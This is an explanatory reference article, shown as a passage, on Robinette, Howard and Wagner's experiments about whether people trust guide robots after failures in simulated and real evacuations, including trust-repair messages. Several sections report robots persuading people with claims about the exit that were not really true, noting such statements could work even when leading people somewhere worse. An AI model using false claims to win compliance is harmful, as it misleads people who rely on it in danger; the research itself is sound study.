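# Paul Robinette's research on robot performance and trust in time-critical situations

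## What did Robinette and his colleagues want to find out, and how did they measure trust?

Between 2012 and 2018 three roboticists, Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner, studied whether people will follow a robot out of a building in an emergency, and whether they still will after watching it make a mistake. Their 2017 paper, *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, describes two online experiments in which people looked for the exit of a virtual maze, with or without a robot guide. After the robot failed once, far fewer people said they trusted it. But when the team ran an evacuation in a real building with artificial smoke, people followed a robot that had just lost its way.

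Robinette did much of this work as a doctoral student at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), where he finished his doctorate in December 2015. Howard, an electrical engineer, had founded a robotics laboratory there, and Wagner, a computer scientist with a first degree in psychology, worked at the Georgia Tech Research Institute. Robinette is now an associate professor at UMass Lowell. Wagner is now an associate professor of aerospace engineering at Penn State and a member of its Rock Ethics Institute. Howard became president of Spelman College in August 2026.

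### Why a building might need a robot guide

Exit signs, floor lighting and announcements show people a way out reasonably well, but they cannot react to the fire. Wagner's 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, gives the example of the World Trade Center in 2001, where announcements told people to go back to their desks. Firefighters can judge the situation better, but they need time to arrive and face serious risk going in.

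In *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* (2013), Robinette, Wagner and Howard imagined robots that already work in a building, cleaning floors or serving food, and switch to guiding people when the alarm sounds. These robots would know which exits were still usable and lead people to them.

An evacuation robot can help only if people follow it. Robinette's earlier work on simulated evacuations found that survival improves significantly only once a certain share of evacuees trust the robots, and put that share between 30% and 80%. Most of those evacuees would not have encountered the robot before, and they would have only seconds to decide whether to follow it.

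Earlier research on trust in robots only partly applied to evacuees. In 2011 Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of 11 papers and found that a robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, a correlation of +0.34. Desai and colleagues had studied operators, who could interrupt a robot's autonomous mode and typically did so when it performed badly. An evacuee has no such control and, as Robinette and colleagues describe it, can only choose between the robot's instructions and his or her own intuition. Robinette's team wanted to know how the robot's first performance affects that choice the next time.

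### The 2012 simulation

The team first tried to watch people make the choice in a small 2012 study by Robinette and Howard, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*. They built a virtual shopping mall that ran in a web browser, with three exits about equally far from where the emergency began. Volunteers used the arrow keys to walk to the back of the mall. Smoke then drifted into view, and a message on the screen announced a fire.

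Each of the 15 volunteers went through seven scenarios in random order. One scenario had no robot, and the other six paired each of two robot designs with each of the three exits. The first design was a tall, three-sided signpost with red stripes and exit signs, and the second was a white cylinder with an arrow on top.

Every volunteer followed the robot in at least two of the six robot scenarios, and five followed it in all six. The two designs got nearly the same ratings. Of the volunteers who stopped following, six said they had followed the robots until they understood the mall better and then took whichever way seemed fastest. Four said a robot lost their trust when it passed a clearly marked exit on the way to a more distant one. The researchers had arranged this to see how far people would go along with the robot.

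Fifteen people are too few for a firm estimate, and these were all male students between 20 and 32. Robinette and Howard attributed some of the volunteers' willingness to follow the robot to novelty. Repetition is a bigger problem, because volunteers knew the mall by the seventh run, so refusing the robot might reflect boredom or a good memory as easily as distrust. The robot also always led people to an exit, though sometimes a less convenient one, so the study didn't show what people do after a robot fails outright.

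The trust measure in these early experiments also didn't distinguish following the robot from trusting it. Looking back on the experiments in 2013, Robinette and colleagues defined their trust metric as the probability that a person follows the robot to an exit, so someone who followed it out of curiosity would count as trusting it.

### Trust as a bet on the robot

The later experiments define trust more narrowly, following Wagner's 2009 dissertation, as a person's belief that the robot will act to reduce a risk the person has taken by relying on it. Wagner usually illustrates this with the trust fall, a game in which one player leans back and another is supposed to catch them. The first player risks nothing by staying upright, but after leaning back depends on the second to prevent a fall.

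In 2015 Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, set out conditions for recognising a situation that demands trust, using the payoff tables of game theory. The person must choose before knowing what the robot will do. If the person relies on the robot, the result must depend on how the robot performs; if the person declines, it must not. And the payoffs must come in a particular order:

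relying on a robot that performs > declining > relying on a robot that fails

For someone actually to trust the robot, there is a further condition: the person must think it sufficiently likely that the robot will perform.

The bonus experiment, the first of the two maze experiments in the 2017 paper, fits this pattern neatly. Participants stood to earn a bonus of $1.00 for leaving the maze within 30 seconds. After that the bonus shrank, reaching zero at 90 seconds. Before they chose, the researchers showed them what people had typically earned:

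| | Robot finds the exit quickly | Robot does not |
|---|---|---|
| Use the robot | about $1.00 | about $0.00 |
| Go alone | about $0.50 | about $0.50 |

A participant who cares only about the money and thinks the robot will guide well with probability *p* can expect to earn *p* × $1.00 + (1 − *p*) × $0.00, or *p* dollars, on average by using it. That is more than the 50 cents from going alone if *p* is above one half. A participant who has just watched the robot fail has reason to lower *p*, and if it falls below one half, going alone pays better.

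The threshold depends on the stakes. In their 2013 paper, Robinette and colleagues gave an evacuee's payoffs on an arbitrary scale: 0 for reaching safety behind the robot, −5 for searching alone and −20 for following a robot that does not get there. If the robot reaches safety with probability *p*, following it is worth −20 × (1 − *p*) on average, which beats −5 only if *p* is above 0.75. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why people might be more selective about following a robot in a real fire than when they risk losing a dollar.

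The framework can be useful even if people don't do this sum in their heads. In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) use game theory's tables but drop its usual assumption that players act out of rational self-interest. They also allow for differences in how much risk people will accept. The framework considers the risk as the person sees it, and the person has to recognise that there is an alternative.

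Wagner and Robinette also tested whether ordinary people mean the same thing by "trust." They had 128 people each read twelve short stories in which Alice or Bob decided whether to rely on the other, with the payoffs stated. Readers then judged whether the decision showed trust. Their judgments agreed with the conditions for trust in 93% of responses to stories that met the conditions and 66% of responses to stories that did not. The overall match, measured by the phi coefficient (φ, a correlation between two yes/no measures that runs from −1 to +1), was +0.592.

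In some stories the outcome depended entirely on the other person, so the chooser's decision changed nothing. Such a decision involves no trust under the definition, but when the chooser stood to gain from the other person performing well, 64% of answers called it trust. People seem to use the word for plain dependence as well as for a risk taken by choice. This is awkward for researchers who ask people whether they trusted a robot and take the answer at face value.

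### Watching people and asking them

The maze experiments measured trust in two ways. Before each of two mazes, participants chose whether to use the robot. This choice is called the decision to follow. After each maze, they answered a survey on whether they had trusted the robot when they made that choice. If they agreed that they had, this counted as self-reported trust.

Either measure can mislead. People may follow a robot because it is new to them, or because any guide seems better than none. They may also say they trusted it when they did not, because that seems the proper answer, which psychologists call social desirability bias. Wagner and Robinette suspected this bias in a maze study with 120 people, nine of whom reported trusting a robot that had moved away from a visible exit and then stopped.

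Robinette and colleagues reasoned that if a scenario really calls for trust, the two measures should correlate. People who follow the robot without reporting trust probably have some other motive, and those who report trust but do not follow are more likely giving a socially desirable answer. The correlation therefore also served as a check on whether the experiment created the kind of risk that the definition requires.

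Besides agreeing and disagreeing, participants could choose a third answer, "Trust was not involved in my decision." In pilot studies, some participants had thought that disagreeing meant they actively distrusted the robot, so the extra option let them report neither trust nor distrust. The researchers counted only the people who said they trusted the robot, so a fall in self-reported trust combines people who came to distrust it with people who felt trust was no longer involved in their decision.

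The survey's timing is also a weakness, because participants filled it in after walking the maze, when they already knew how the robot had done. Even in the first round, they were recalling their choice, and the outcome may have influenced their answers. The decision to follow the robot doesn't have this problem, since participants made it before walking the maze.

Both measures are all-or-nothing. Wagner and colleagues prefer this to a rating scale because people tend to pick the middle of a scale, and because some decisions, like leaning back in a trust fall, are all-or-nothing themselves. The drawback is that a person who follows the robot with serious misgivings looks the same in the data as one who follows it happily.

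### Recruiting online

For the maze experiments, the team recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. The bonus experiment had 106 participants. The emergency experiment, which replaced the bonus money with the "survival" of the participant's character, had 129. Participants needed a 95% acceptance rate on their previous work, and each could take part only once. The researchers discarded data from people whose written comments were missing, repetitive or made no sense.

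Recruiting this way is quick and cheap. In *Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies* (2014), Robinette, Wagner and Howard reported that a survey about robots' guidance instructions, which paid $0.50 per response, drew 120 responses in about two hours at its peak. The participants are also more varied than the students who fill most university experiments. The supply of new people removed the worst flaw of the 2012 study, because participants no longer had to go through seven evacuations of the same mall. The researchers could now study a person's first meeting with a robot and the next decision that person made.

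By running the experiments online, the researchers gave up real danger. Someone at home can leave the maze by closing the browser, and Robinette and colleagues concede that pretending is unlikely to produce the adrenaline of an actual emergency. This matters because the definition of trust requires a person to have put something at risk, and participants risked either a dollar or a simulated life. Researchers can hardly endanger people to solve this problem. Wagner later argued that simulations still have a role in evacuation research, but that experiments with real robots in real settings should support their results.

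### The order of events

The maze experiments came before the building experiment, although they were published later (in 2017 rather than 2016), so the maze paper is not a correction of the building experiment. Wagner and Robinette's article lists the maze study as under review at the journal *Human Factors* in 2014. Robinette, Wagner and Howard then wrote a Georgia Tech technical report, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015). On March 4, 2015, the team submitted the paper to *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*, which eventually published it.

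The building experiment appeared in March 2016, while the maze paper was still in review. The team had expected the maze result to hold there too. Wagner and colleagues write that they predicted people would refuse a robot that had already made navigation errors. The team revised the maze paper again that April and August, and the journal published it online in January 2017.

By then they knew that the two lines of work disagreed, and they acknowledge this in the paper's closing pages. They write that people in physical simulations of emergencies tend to overtrust robots, meaning that they rely on them more than the robots' record justifies, and that it is difficult to determine which setting comes closer to how people would react in a real emergency. The abstract omits this caution and ends by concluding that a robot's mistake "will cause" a person to trust it significantly less in later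 interactions.

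## How much did one failure lower trust in the virtual maze?

In both experiments of the 2017 paper, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points after it guided them badly through one maze. Their decisions about using the robot again differed more between conditions. When a slow exit seemed to cost them money, 70% used it again, compared with about 50% when a slow exit meant that their character would not survive.

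### The procedure

Participants first read about the task, saw pictures of the exit and the robot, and practised moving through a maze with the arrow keys. The researchers then showed them example outcomes, each with a route drawn on a map. Participants then completed two rounds, each with a different maze. In each round, they made a choice about the robot, went through the maze and answered the survey.

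The robot behaved in one of three ways:

- With efficient guidance, it went straight to the exit, which it could reach within 30 seconds.
- With circuitous guidance, it tried many routes and could reach the exit in 90 seconds.
- With incorrect guidance, it went directly to a corner with no exit and stopped there after about 30 seconds, at least another 30 seconds from the real exit.

Each participant met only one kind of guidance, and the robot repeated it in the second maze. Participants did not know that it would.

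Robinette and colleagues chose these two failures after trying four others in pilot studies. In those, the robot circled an obstacle, circled a large part of the building, searched everywhere except where the exit was, or kept bumping into a wall just short of the exit. People were slow to notice that anything was wrong. Some followed the endlessly searching robot for more than 15 minutes, and people who watched the robot hit the wall did not understand that it was stuck. Dropping these failures kept the experiment short, so the results describe failures people can recognise, which give them more reason to stop following the robot than failures they don't notice.

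Robinette and colleagues predicted that people would both report trust in the robot and rely on it in a scenario that required trust. They expected reported trust to fall significantly after the robot performed badly, and to be lower after incorrect guidance than after circuitous guidance, which still ended at the exit. In their January 2015 technical report, they had also predicted that the robot's performance would affect the decision to follow it more in the emergency experiment than in the bonus experiment. They left this prediction out of the published paper but still drew conclusions from the difference between the two experiments.

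### When a slow exit seemed to cost money

The robot in the bonus experiment was a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot. Of the 106 participants, 90 (84.9%) used it as a guide in the first maze, knowing nothing about how it would perform. The team kept recruiting until 30 people had followed each kind of guide, and the results for the second maze cover only these 90 people.

After efficient guidance, 25 of 30 people (83%) chose to use the robot again, compared with 42 of 60 (70%) after a failure. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size (p = 0.172). Reported trust differed much more. After efficient guidance, 24 of 30 people (80%) said they trusted the robot, compared with 24 of 60 (40%) after a failure (p < 0.001).

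The "53%" in the paper's abstract is a drop of 53 percentage points. Among people whose robot failed, 93% reported trust in the first round and 40% in the second, a relative drop of 57%.

So people's answers and their choices had come apart. In the second round, the 90 people divided like this:

| | Reported trust | Did not report trust |
|---|---|---|
| Took the robot | 44 | 23 |
| Went alone | 4 | 19 |

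The phi coefficient sets the people whose answers matched their choices (44 and 19) against those whose answers did not (23 and 4). The numbers under the root are the row and column totals:

φ = (44 × 19 − 23 × 4) / √(67 × 23 × 48 × 42) = 744 / 1,763 ≈ +0.42

φ would be +1 if everyone who chose the robot had reported trusting it and nobody else had. Robinette and colleagues call +0.42 a strong correlation, but it was lower than the first round's +0.628, and a quarter of the 90 people chose a robot they did not say they trusted. Wagner and colleagues had expected both measures to fall after poor guidance, but later wrote that this prediction was wrong.

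Research on robot operators had given Robinette's team reason to expect otherwise. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) put people in charge of a robot whose autonomous mode became less reliable at different points in a run. These drops affected the operators' trust and when and how often they switched modes. But those operators could switch modes and keep the robot, whereas a participant in the virtual maze who turned down the robot had to search alone. Desai and colleagues also found that operators tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

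Participants' written comments in the 2017 paper give little support to Wagner and colleagues' conclusion that people kept a robot they did not trust because they thought a poor guide was better than none. Of the 20 people who used a failed robot again without reporting trust in it, 12 gave curiosity as the reason, and only two said the robot did better than they would alone. Of the 22 who used a failed robot again and said they trusted it, seven said it did better than they would alone, six expected it to improve, and six had not noticed that it performed poorly.

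Curiosity is a problem for this design because participants could see what the robot would do next only by using it. Money was also a weaker motive than the researchers had assumed. When they asked participants what mattered most, 55 said money, 25 said time and 24 said fun.

Robinette and colleagues concluded that using money as the risk in research on high-risk trust may be methodologically flawed. The bonus experiment is thin evidence for such a broad claim. Participants were playing for a dollar a round, and the researchers had told them that choosing the robot or not would not directly affect their bonus. (Everyone received the full $2.00 in the end, but nobody knew that beforehand.)

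A more recent study, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), linked the money more directly to the robot. The researchers gave 326 people $10 each and had them bet $2 at a time, either on a robot arm putting a bottle in the trash or on a coin toss. They combined each bet with the person's confidence in it into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). After people watched the robot push the bottle instead of picking it up, the score fell by 3.4 points on average. Everyone saw the next video whichever way they bet, so they had no reason to bet on the robot out of curiosity. This suggests that small sums can work as a risk if people lose them only by relying on the robot.

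People's opinions of a robot also differed from their behaviour in another experiment. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) reviews this earlier work, in which people rated a faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its errors did not affect whether they went along with it.

### When a slow exit meant not surviving

For the emergency experiment, the researchers told participants that the study was about how people leave a building, and asked them to act as they would in a real emergency. The screen showed a countdown beside the word "EMERGENCY!", and each round ended after 60 seconds whether or not the person had found the exit. The TurtleBot now carried emergency signs and waved two arms. In the example outcomes, people with a good robot typically survived, people with a bad one typically did not, and about half of those without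 a robot survived.

Fewer people wanted the robot this time. Of 129 participants, 90 (69.8%) took it into the first maze, and many participants commented that they were unwilling to trust a machine with their survival. Among the 90 who did take it, the second round went as follows, with the bonus experiment for comparison:

| Second round | After efficient guidance | After a failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
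| Bonus: took the robot again | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 13 points |
| Bonus: reported trust | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 40 points |
| Emergency: took the robot again | 29 of 30 (97%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 47 points |
| Emergency: reported trust | 27 of 30 (90%) | 21 of 60 (35%) | 55 points |

Reported trust again fell by 53 points after a failure, but this time people also became less likely to use the robot. Robinette and colleagues give φ as +0.745 for the second round. The counts in their table of comments give about +0.73, because the table has 31 people keeping a failed robot, whereas the text and test results imply 30. Moving one person in the table from "took the robot without reporting trust" to "went alone without reporting trust" brings φ to +0.745, so the error is probably in the table. It doesn't affect the conclusion.

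Most participants who gave up on the robot said it had performed poorly. Participants also seem to have taken the scenario fairly seriously. One wrote, "Burning building, needed to get out," and almost everyone who did not survive the first round vowed to survive the second. But 13 of the people who kept a failed robot gave curiosity as a reason, which is hard to imagine in a real fire. Another participant went alone but still counted as trusting the robot, because they trusted it not to find the exit.

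### Did it matter how the robot failed?

Circuitous and incorrect guidance had almost the same effect. In the bonus experiment, 21 of 30 people used the robot again after each kind of failure, and 12 of 30 reported trusting it. In the emergency experiment, 14 of 30 people used the robot again after circuitous guidance and 16 of 30 did so after incorrect guidance (p = 0.606). Robinette and colleagues concluded that the manner of failure does not matter.

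Groups of 30 are too small to rule out a sizeable difference, since the margin of error on the emergency comparison is roughly 25 points either way. The two failures also cost participants about the same amount of money, and if anything the incorrect robot, which never found the exit, cost them less. The circuitous robot reached the exit at 90 seconds, by which time the bonus was gone and the emergency round had been over for 30 seconds. The incorrect robot stranded participants at 30 seconds, so with luck they could still get out at 60 seconds and keep 50 cents.

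Violette and colleagues compared failures that looked less alike than the two in the maze, and found larger differences. The 3.4-point fall came after the robot failed to grip the bottle. Freezing for 15 seconds lowered the score by about 2.5 points, and picking up the wrong object lowered it less or not at all. When the robot threw away a reusable flask and left the bottle on the table, 42% of viewers thought it had succeeded. The statistical evidence that failure type matters was weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for several tests), but it suggests that the maze result may be specific to two similar failures.

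### What the two experiments can support

The clearest result came from the emergency experiment, where people abandoned a failed robot much more often than an efficient one. Everyone in these comparisons had used the robot in the first round, so use could only fall from 100%. In the bonus experiment, it fell by 17 percentage points even after efficient guidance, mostly because people wanted to try the maze themselves. The difference in use between the efficient and failed groups therefore measures the failure's effect better than the drop between rounds does.

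The paper doesn't report a direct test of whether people were less forgiving in the emergency than when playing for a bonus. By this reference's own calculation, comparing the 42 of 60 people who kept a failed robot in the bonus experiment with the 30 of 60 in the emergency experiment gives χ² of about 5.0 and p of about 0.025. (χ² measures how far the counts are from what would be expected if the groups did not differ.) Using the table's count of 31 instead of 30 gives p of about 0.04. The difference is probably real, though the evidence is not overwhelming.

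It is much harder to say what caused the difference between the experiments. The researchers designed the emergency experiment after seeing the bonus results, and did not randomly assign people to the two experiments. Along with the stakes, they changed the robot's appearance, the instructions, the timer and the cutoff. The cutoff alone could matter a good deal. In the bonus experiment, a robot that took a circuitous route eventually brought people to the exit, and some of them did not realise it had done badly, whereas in the emergency experiment the round ended with the person still inside the building.

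The paper's title refers to time pressure, but the effect of that pressure is unknown because participants in both experiments were racing a clock and the researchers ran no version without one.

The results also leave out what people did next if they refused the robot in the first round (16 in the bonus experiment and 39 in the emergency). The remaining people in the emergency group had accepted the robot despite the warning about survival, so they may have been unusually willing to rely on it. If so, it is more striking that half of them stopped relying on it after one failure.

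The fall in reported trust isn't strictly the effect of a single failure, because the robot had failed again for anyone who took it in the second round before they answered the second survey. Only the second decision about whether to follow the robot came after exactly one failure. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, warn that measuring trust after a run hides changes during it and can give too much weight to its beginning or end. In the first round of the bonus experiment, however, knowing the outcome does not seem to have lowered reported trust. Of the people whose robot had just failed, 93% said they had trusted it when they chose it, compared with a little over 80% of those whose robot had done well.

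The paper reports that both measures fell after a failure in the emergency experiment, with χ² below 0.01 and p below 0.001. Those values can't both be right, because a χ² that small corresponds to a p above 0.9. The comparisons between efficient and failed robots don't depend on them. Recalculating from the counts gives the printed χ² of 19.29 for the decision to follow.

Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that people might decide differently in a real emergency, but they cite comments showing that many participants badly wanted to get out in time. They also note that they measured trust at only two moments, while a person following a robot through a building can change their mind at any point. They suggest tracking trust continuously as a robot fails and tries to recover.

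## Could the robot win trust back after a mistake?

In a later online experiment, a robot that had just taken people on a needless detour won back many of them with a one-sentence promise to be a better guide. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, found that only 24% of people followed the robot out of a virtual office during a fire alarm if it said nothing, while about 79% did if it made the promise during the alarm. Only 40% followed it if it made a nearly identical promise straight after the detour.

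Trust repair is something a robot says or does after a failure to make people willing to rely on it again. The team took the idea from research on how people forgive each other. In an investment game, Schweitzer and colleagues had found that players forgave a partner's honest mistakes if the partner promised to do better, but that an apology without a promise had no effect. Robinette's team expected both promises and apologies to work for a robot, and did not expect the timing to matter.

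### The virtual office experiment

Participants practised moving around, then started at the main entrance of a simulated office. A TurtleBot like the one in the emergency experiment led them to a meeting room. It either went straight there (efficient guidance) or first went through and around another room (circuitous guidance). In the meeting room, the robot thanked them, and a question appeared on the screen about whether the robot had done a good job.

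The emergency began with a message telling participants that they heard a fire alarm and would not survive unless they got out quickly. A timer gave them 30 seconds to leave by any route, and their choice did not affect their pay. The robot pointed towards an unmarked exit, a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away, and participants could also go back the way they had come. Unlike in the maze, participants who did not want to follow the robot had an obvious alternative.

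Each participant saw one of eight conditions. The robot took the detour in all but the first. Its messages appeared in a speech bubble.

| Robot's message | When | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| None, after efficient guidance | – | 40 of 56 (71%) |
| None, after circuitous guidance | – | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Empty speech bubble | In the emergency | 15 of 38 (39%) |
| "I promise to be a better guide next time." | After the detour | 10 of 25 (40%) |
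| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get here." | After the detour | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| "I promise to be a better guide this time." | In the emergency | 26 of 33 (79%) |
| "I'm very sorry it took so long to get to the meeting room." | In the emergency | 21 of 34 (62%) |
| "This exit is closer." | In the emergency | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The counts for the six speech-bubble groups are a reconstruction from the paper's group sizes, p-values and total of 170 followers. They reproduce the reported p-values. (The χ² values printed beside those p-values don't match them, a slip that also occurs in the maze paper.)

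The detour broke trust, as intended. Of the people who took it without any message, 36% said the robot had guided them well, compared with 98% after efficient guidance, and self-reported trust was 21% compared with 66%. All three messages given during the emergency raised the share of people who followed the robot significantly above the 24% in the circuitous control group. The two early messages did not, nor did an empty speech bubble, which the team had included to check whether a bubble simply drew attention to the robot.

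Robinette and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how certain the next decision is to happen. A promise to do better "next time" refers to an occasion that may never come, whereas "this time" refers to something already happening. The experiment didn't test this conjecture.

The message about the exit gave people a reason to follow the robot, but the reason was not really true, because the two exits were about equally far away. Nobody checked, and 73% followed. The robot had not shown that it could guide any better than before, so a false or mistaken statement could presumably have worked just as well if the robot had been leading people somewhere worse. People who distrusted the robot also seldom needed its help. Of the 149 who did not follow it, 126 went to the nearby marked exit and only five failed to find a way out.

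### Was it really the timing?

The direct evidence that timing mattered comes from the promises. The early and late promises differed significantly (p = 0.003), but the early and late apologies did not (p = 0.089). Only the late messages did significantly better than the control, though the early ones were also ahead of it by about 16 percentage points. In the two early groups combined, 24 of 59 participants followed the robot, compared with 14 of 58 in the control group (p ≈ 0.06). This is weak evidence that early messages help a little.

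The team's exclusions are a bigger concern. They recruited 480 people and discarded 30 for reasons such as repeat participation, leaving 450. They then removed another 131 who could not pick out the robot's message from a list of nine options, leaving 319. The two control groups, which had no speech bubbles, kept 56 and 58 people. That is about what an even split of the 450 across eight groups would give, so the losses must have fallen almost entirely on the other six. Only those six groups were limited to people who had paid attention to the robot, which could be why an empty bubble, an early promise and an early apology all ended up near 40%.

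The empty-bubble group, which also shrank, is therefore probably a better comparison than the circuitous control. The late promise and the message about the closer exit still did clearly better than the empty bubble (p ≈ 0.001 and 0.003). The late apology also did better, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

The memory check may also have made late messages look more effective than early ones. People who followed the robot in the emergency had its message in front of them, and were probably more likely to remember it than people who ran for the exit sign. If so, the check removed more non-followers from the late groups. In a deliberately harsh scenario, both promise groups started with 56 people, nobody removed from the late group had followed the robot, and people removed from the early group had followed it at the control's rate of 24%. Following would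 then be 46% after the late promise and about 31% after the early one, a gap that chance could explain (p of about 0.1). If the control's rate is applied to the people removed from both groups, the late promise stays well ahead.

Other things changed along with the timing:

- The early promise referred to "next time" and the late one to "this time", so the wording may have mattered more than the moment.
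- The question about whether the robot had done a good job came between the early message and the emergency. People who had just read an apology then had to think about the mistake again.
- The team added the late apology and promise only after the early ones had failed, so the groups were probably not running side by side.

Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, repeated the comparison with new participants and got a similar result. After an early message, 23% followed the robot, compared with 70% after a late one. (They summarise the 2015 result as 40% against 79% for an apology or a promise, but those figures fit only the promise.)

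Nayyar and Wagner also tried to find out why timing mattered. When they shortened the survey between the detour and the emergency, the share of people who followed the robot rose to 33% after an early message and fell to 58% after a late one. This could be because people quickly forget both the repair and the mistake, but neither change was significant. When they showed the late message for only three seconds, 53% followed. They conclude that people have to read and absorb a message for it to work, although a drop from 70% to 53% in groups of about 30 could easily be chance.

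Their most useful variation removed the emergency and just asked people to leave. In that version, 42% followed the robot after an early message and 50% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. The advantage of a late message may therefore depend on urgency, perhaps because people under time pressure notice fewer cues and give more weight to the most immediate ones.

The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke, but it also filtered participants by a memory check, which 234 of 558 failed. The late message also stayed on screen for as long as the robot was in view, which gave followers even more opportunity to remember it.

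### Giving people a reason

If "This exit is closer" persuaded people without any improvement in the robot's performance, perhaps any reason would persuade them. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested this in another virtual office. The robot led each participant in a figure eight around cubicles on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, a crowd of animated characters ran left while the robot pointed right. The two exits were equally far away.

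The robot always asked, "Excuse me, would you like to follow me?" In three of the four conditions it added a reason. The researchers modelled one of these reasons on work by Langer and colleagues, who had found that people comply more with a request that merely sounds as if it contains a reason. They called this a placebic explanation.

| What the robot added | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message at all (from an earlier experiment) | 12% |
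| Nothing beyond the request | 22% |
| "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

About 60 people saw each message. The last two messages did significantly better than silence, and the one about the closest exit also beat the bare request. The bare request and the placebic reason did not differ significantly from silence, so the experiment doesn't show that an empty explanation works. The strongest message made a claim about the exit that, like "This exit is closer" in 2015, was not really true.

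The figure for silence came from an earlier experiment in the same virtual office, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to silence or a message. The comparison also included no group whose robot had guided well. The messages may have repaired damage from the detour, or they may just have given people a reason to ignore the crowd, which 78% had followed when the robot was silent.

A second experiment, with 116 people in the analysis, compared the short explanation about the closest exit with a long one describing the emergency, the robot's knowledge of the building and its camera. The long explanation persuaded no more people (39%, compared with 42% for the short one) and added 7.47 seconds to the evacuation. Nayyar and colleagues give p = 0.004 for the delay, but the test statistic they report corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. Still, there is little reason to prefer the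 long explanation, which seems to slow people down without persuading more of them.

Participants' accounts didn't match their movements very well. In the first experiment, 47% said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance, but about 31% ended up in the corridor to the robot's exit, according to the motion data. Only 38% believed the robot would find an exit quickly.

### Do newer experiments agree?

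The closest recent test of repair timing is *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), in which people built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat-based AI assistant that made mistakes. Trust was significantly higher when the assistant acknowledged its mistakes than when it made no repair. In contrast to the office result, early repair tended to work better than late repair. The LEGO task wasn't an emergency, so the two results needn't conflict, but the newer one counts against treating "wait until the next decision" as a general rule for machines that make mistakes.

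Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, followed trust over time in a firefighting game. Halfway through, the robot declined to help for 30 seconds. Half of the 38 players read only "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10:

| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
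| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust had almost fully recovered by the end. So a message at the moment of the violation can help later, at least when the robot has a good excuse and then goes back to being useful. Robinette's participants, by contrast, saw no good performance between the early message and their decision. Webb and colleagues didn't compare different timings, and they misread the 2015 study when they cite it as support for explaining during a violation. The messages that worked in that study came during the later emergency, well after the detour.

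Newer research is less encouraging about how much a robot can repair trust with words. Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 experiments with 3,763 participants and found that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect of repair was small. In Hindi (2025), *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, Esterwood calls the effect so small "that it's not practically meaningful." That is hard to reconcile with a promise that raised the share of people following the robot from 24% to 79%. Part of the explanation may be that Robinette's team counted people who followed the robot, and a promise can persuade someone to follow a robot without improving their opinion of it. The team asked about trust in the final survey but published the answers only for the two control groups, so the paper doesn't show whether the late promise also repaired self-reported trust.

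Other experiments also found partial recovery. Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, had 39 people work with an industrial robot in virtual reality and found that openly communicating the failure and the next steps restored some of the lost trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), an apology improved how people felt about the robot's communication more than their belief in its competence. Optimistic participants tolerated a single error and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic ones wanted to see the robot correct itself. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025), in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, found that people generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies.

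Robinette later co-wrote *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (Nagy, Khavas and colleagues, 2025), which compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after a robot repeatedly let people down in a shared online task. Compensation was the most effective at restoring trust and willingness to work with the robot again.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier findings that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust, and that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. In the virtual office, the robot that promised to be a better guide kept its promise by heading for a nearby exit, and the experiment ended there.

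## Why did people in a real building follow a robot that had just failed?

All 26 people in the main part of the building experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. Researchers have offered several explanations, but none is enough by itself. The best-supported explanation is that many people never considered another way out. Some may also have followed because they thought the experiment required it.

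### The building experiment

Robinette, Howard and Wagner ran the experiment with two graduate research assistants, Wenchen Li and Robert Allen, and published it as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). The results cover 42 volunteers, mostly college students. The researchers told the volunteers they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article and answer questions about it, but did not mention an emergency. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers also said they were testing how well the robot could guide people.

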